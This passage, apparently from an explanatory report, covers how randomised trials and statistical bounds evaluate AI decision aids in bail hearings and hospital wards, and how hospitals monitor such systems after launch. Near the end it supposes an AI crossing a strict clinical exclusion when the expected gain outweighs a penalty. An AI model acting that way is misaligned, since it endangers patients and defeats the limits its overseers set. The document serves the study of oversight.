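| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The advice made little difference overall. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high risk scores.

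Similar totals could still hide better judgement, if the judge demanded bail from the same number of people but chose them more accurately. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court, and demanding bail from someone who would have turned up anyway. Nobody can see the second kind, because it depends on what people given bail would have done on a signature. The comparison is still possible:

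1. Let m be the share of all arrestees whom the judge releases and who miss court, b the share given bail, and t the unknown share who would miss court if everyone were released.
2. The people given bail include t − m who would have missed court, so the mistaken bail decisions are b − (t − m).
3. All mistakes together are m + b − (t − m) = 2m + b − t.
4. Because the advice was random, t is the same with and without it on average, and it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

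With the interim counts, m rises from 23.1% to 23.3% and b from 25.2% to 25.6%. The error rate is therefore about 2 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 points higher with the advice. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the advice could have helped or hurt moderately without the trial detecting it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided alone, although no case in the trial was decided that way. In the cases without advice, the algorithm and the judge disagreed 284 times, and only those cases can show which makes fewer mistakes. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge demanded bail where the algorithm recommended release, so the analysis has to allow for every possible outcome of release. The resulting ranges were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would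 make significantly more mistakes than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to demand bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

The design assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. It would fail if a judge told people what the algorithm had predicted and this changed how they behaved.

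Its measure of a good decision is also narrower than prevented harm, because it covers whether the judge identified the people who would have missed court but not whether bail made them turn up. On the ward, a decision to treat a patient who was going to die would count as correct even if the treatment did nothing. A trial has to compare survival to support a claim of lives saved.

Hospitals have begun to run randomised trials of AI advice, with mixed results. In *Just Trial Once* (2025), Chen and Oberst describe as a failure the PROTEUS trial, in which AI helped doctors read heart ultrasound scans. They report more positive results from the INSPIRE trials, which tested advice on choosing antibiotics for pneumonia and urinary tract infections. That advice was based on predictions of which patients had resistant bacteria. A trial that measures which drug doctors choose usually needs fewer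 patients than one that measures deaths, but it doesn't show whether the advice saves lives.

### When the AI changes after the trial

Developers update AI systems far more often than anyone can repeat a trial. Chen and Oberst work out what an earlier trial can reveal about a new version. Their main example is an AI that sends alerts about patients at risk, in a trial that randomises groups of clinicians to different models or to none. They assume that:

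- A model affects a patient only through its output for that patient and through its overall performance, which determines how far clinicians trust it.
- The same alert never leads to a worse outcome when it comes from a better-performing model.
- When a model sends no alert, clinicians act as they would without a model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival.

The analyst can then estimate a range for the new model's value. For patients the new model would not flag, the analyst uses the outcomes of trial patients who got no alert. For patients it would flag, outcomes after an alert from a worse model give a lower limit, and outcomes after an alert from a better model give an upper limit. If no model in the trial flagged patients of that kind, survival among them could be anything from 0 to 100%.

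Chen and Oberst test this in a simulation with four equally common types of patient. The survival rates they built into it give the following results, before allowing for chance:

| | Accuracy in predicting disease | True survival | Range from the earlier trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts (in the trial) | – | 30% | – |
| Model 1 (in the trial) | 42.5% | 44% | – |
| Model 2 (in the trial) | 37.5% | 57% | – |
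| New model A | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| New model B | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

Model A flags the patients who gain most from an alert. Model B predicts disease best, so an overseer who chose by accuracy would pick it, but half of its alerts are for the most obviously ill patients, whom clinicians are already watching. The earlier trial is enough to show that A is better than B and better than anything the trial tested.

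The range widens when a new version issues alerts for patients who would have received none under earlier versions. Suppose the trial tested alerts for patients with a risk above 30%, and the update lowers the threshold to 20%. If a tenth of patients fall between the two thresholds, the range is at least ten percentage points wide, more than three times the ward AI's claimed gain.

A trial that includes two models with different performance can expose false assumptions. If patients flagged by both models do worse under the better model, the assumption about trust is wrong. If patients flagged by neither model fare differently under the two, clinicians must be reacting to the lack of an alert. That seems a real danger with a trusted model, because clinicians may assume that a patient it doesn't flag is safe. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in the same trial. They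 also acknowledge that a single performance score may be too simple, since a model can improve overall while getting worse for one group of patients.

The method requires the overseer to run the new model on the patients from the old trial, so the hospital must keep every input the model would need. The result also applies only while patients and the rest of their care resemble those in the trial.

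### Limiting the harm to experts' accuracy

AI advice can raise experts' average accuracy while causing them to make some mistakes they would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, try to cap how often this happens. In the systems they study, the AI narrows a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and the expert must choose from the shorter list. The clearest harm occurs when the expert would have chosen the right answer but the AI removed it.

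Before using the system, the hospital can estimate how often this would happen if it has past cases with known diagnoses and a record of what experts said without help. This is easier than estimating harm from treatment, because the correct diagnosis stays the same whatever the expert says.

Suppose that, in 1,000 such cases, experts were right in 770, and the AI would have removed the right answer in 20 of those. In the 230 cases they got wrong, the AI would have kept the right answer in 200. The estimated harm depends on what shortening the list does to experts when the right answer stays on it:

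- If it never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the harm is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Nobody can test this assumption, because it compares two answers by the same expert to the same case.
- If it never lowers the chance of a right answer, the harm is between 2% and 22%. The upper limit adds the 200 cases because the experts' mistakes could fall on different cases once they use the system. An experiment can test this weaker assumption.

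To keep the harm below a limit α under the stronger assumption, Straitouri and colleagues adjust how many answers the AI removes until

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of past cases and k is how many of them the system would have harmed. With 500 cases and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 4. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next case, so the guarantee holds on average for new cases that resemble the old ones.

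The method was tested on data from people identifying objects in distorted photographs, including 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used a system that narrows the answer options. Every setting that removed any options did some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a hospital that wants that limit has to accept more mistakes overall. The guarantee covers the average case and treats every mistake as equally bad, so a system could stay within its limit while concentrating its harm on patients with one rare disease.

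### Randomising a small share of decisions

After a trial ends, the hospital could keep randomising a few decisions, so that its records still include the baseline and the overseer can score the AI's forecasts for both options.

Detecting a small difference takes a long time when only a small share of decisions is randomised. If the ward randomised 8% of its decisions, as in the debt-collection simulation, it would enrol about 80 patients a year and need more than 70 years to detect a three-point gain. Fifty such wards together could detect it in about 18 months.

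Alternatively, a trial can include everyone but assign only a tenth to usual care. It would then need about 17,000 patients, compared with 5,900 in an equal split, but only 1,700 would get usual care instead of 2,900. This design suits a hospital that expects the AI to be better and can recruit widely.

Randomising is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is better. The ward's records are compatible with anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 10.5, so the hospital isn't knowingly giving worse care to patients in either arm. A hospital that gives the AI control of every patient is also taking a risk with them, and without a comparison group it may never learn whether the AI helped or harmed them.

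The case is weaker when a mistake can't be undone. Zhao suggests that cautious trial and error can work for a low-cost message to a patient, but that a drug or device may need prior evidence and close supervision. For messages, researchers can run a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each decision instead of each person. An app that decides five times a day whether to suggest a walk makes 150 randomised decisions for one user in a month. These trials usually measure an immediate response, such as steps in the next hour, which Zhao cautions may not lead to lasting health.

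Randomising access to the advice, as in Dane County, is less intrusive than randomising the treatment, because a person still makes every decision. But the overseer learns less about the AI's own choices, since clinicians may reject the advice in the cases that matter most.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose the ward AI's treatment causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial that treats 2,900 patients has only a 25% chance of including at least one such death. If the trial finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

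The hospital's next step depends on whether anyone would recognise the reaction. If the reaction is distinctive, the hospital can find it by monitoring patients without a comparison group, and 30,000 treated patients would give a 95% chance of at least one case. If it looks like an ordinary death from the illness, the hospital can detect it only with a comparison group, and detecting a rise from one death in 10,000 patients to two would take about 235,000 patients per arm.

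An AI's estimate of how many rare disasters it prevents is just as hard to check, because no hospital can let the blocked actions through to see what happens. The overseer can look at near misses, which are more common, such as dangerous doses that a pharmacist caught. But the overseer should then require the AI to provide evidence that fewer near misses lead to fewer deaths.

Some actions need a fixed prohibition. Zhao warns against representing a strict clinical exclusion only as a large penalty in the AI's objective, because the AI may violate the exclusion if the expected gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty. A rule against giving patients drugs to which they have a recorded allergy works better as a block in the software. For irreversible actions that are sometimes necessary, requiring a clinician's approval can serve the same purpose, though it causes delay.

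Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes, the mix of actions and how often clinicians override the AI after launch, and responding to any substantial change with a review, a return to the previous system or a new study. Hospitals that use the same AI should pool their reports, because each may see only one or two cases of a rare harm. Before launch, they should agree how many suspected cases will lead them to stop using the AI, because many more patients may die before the evidence is conclusive.
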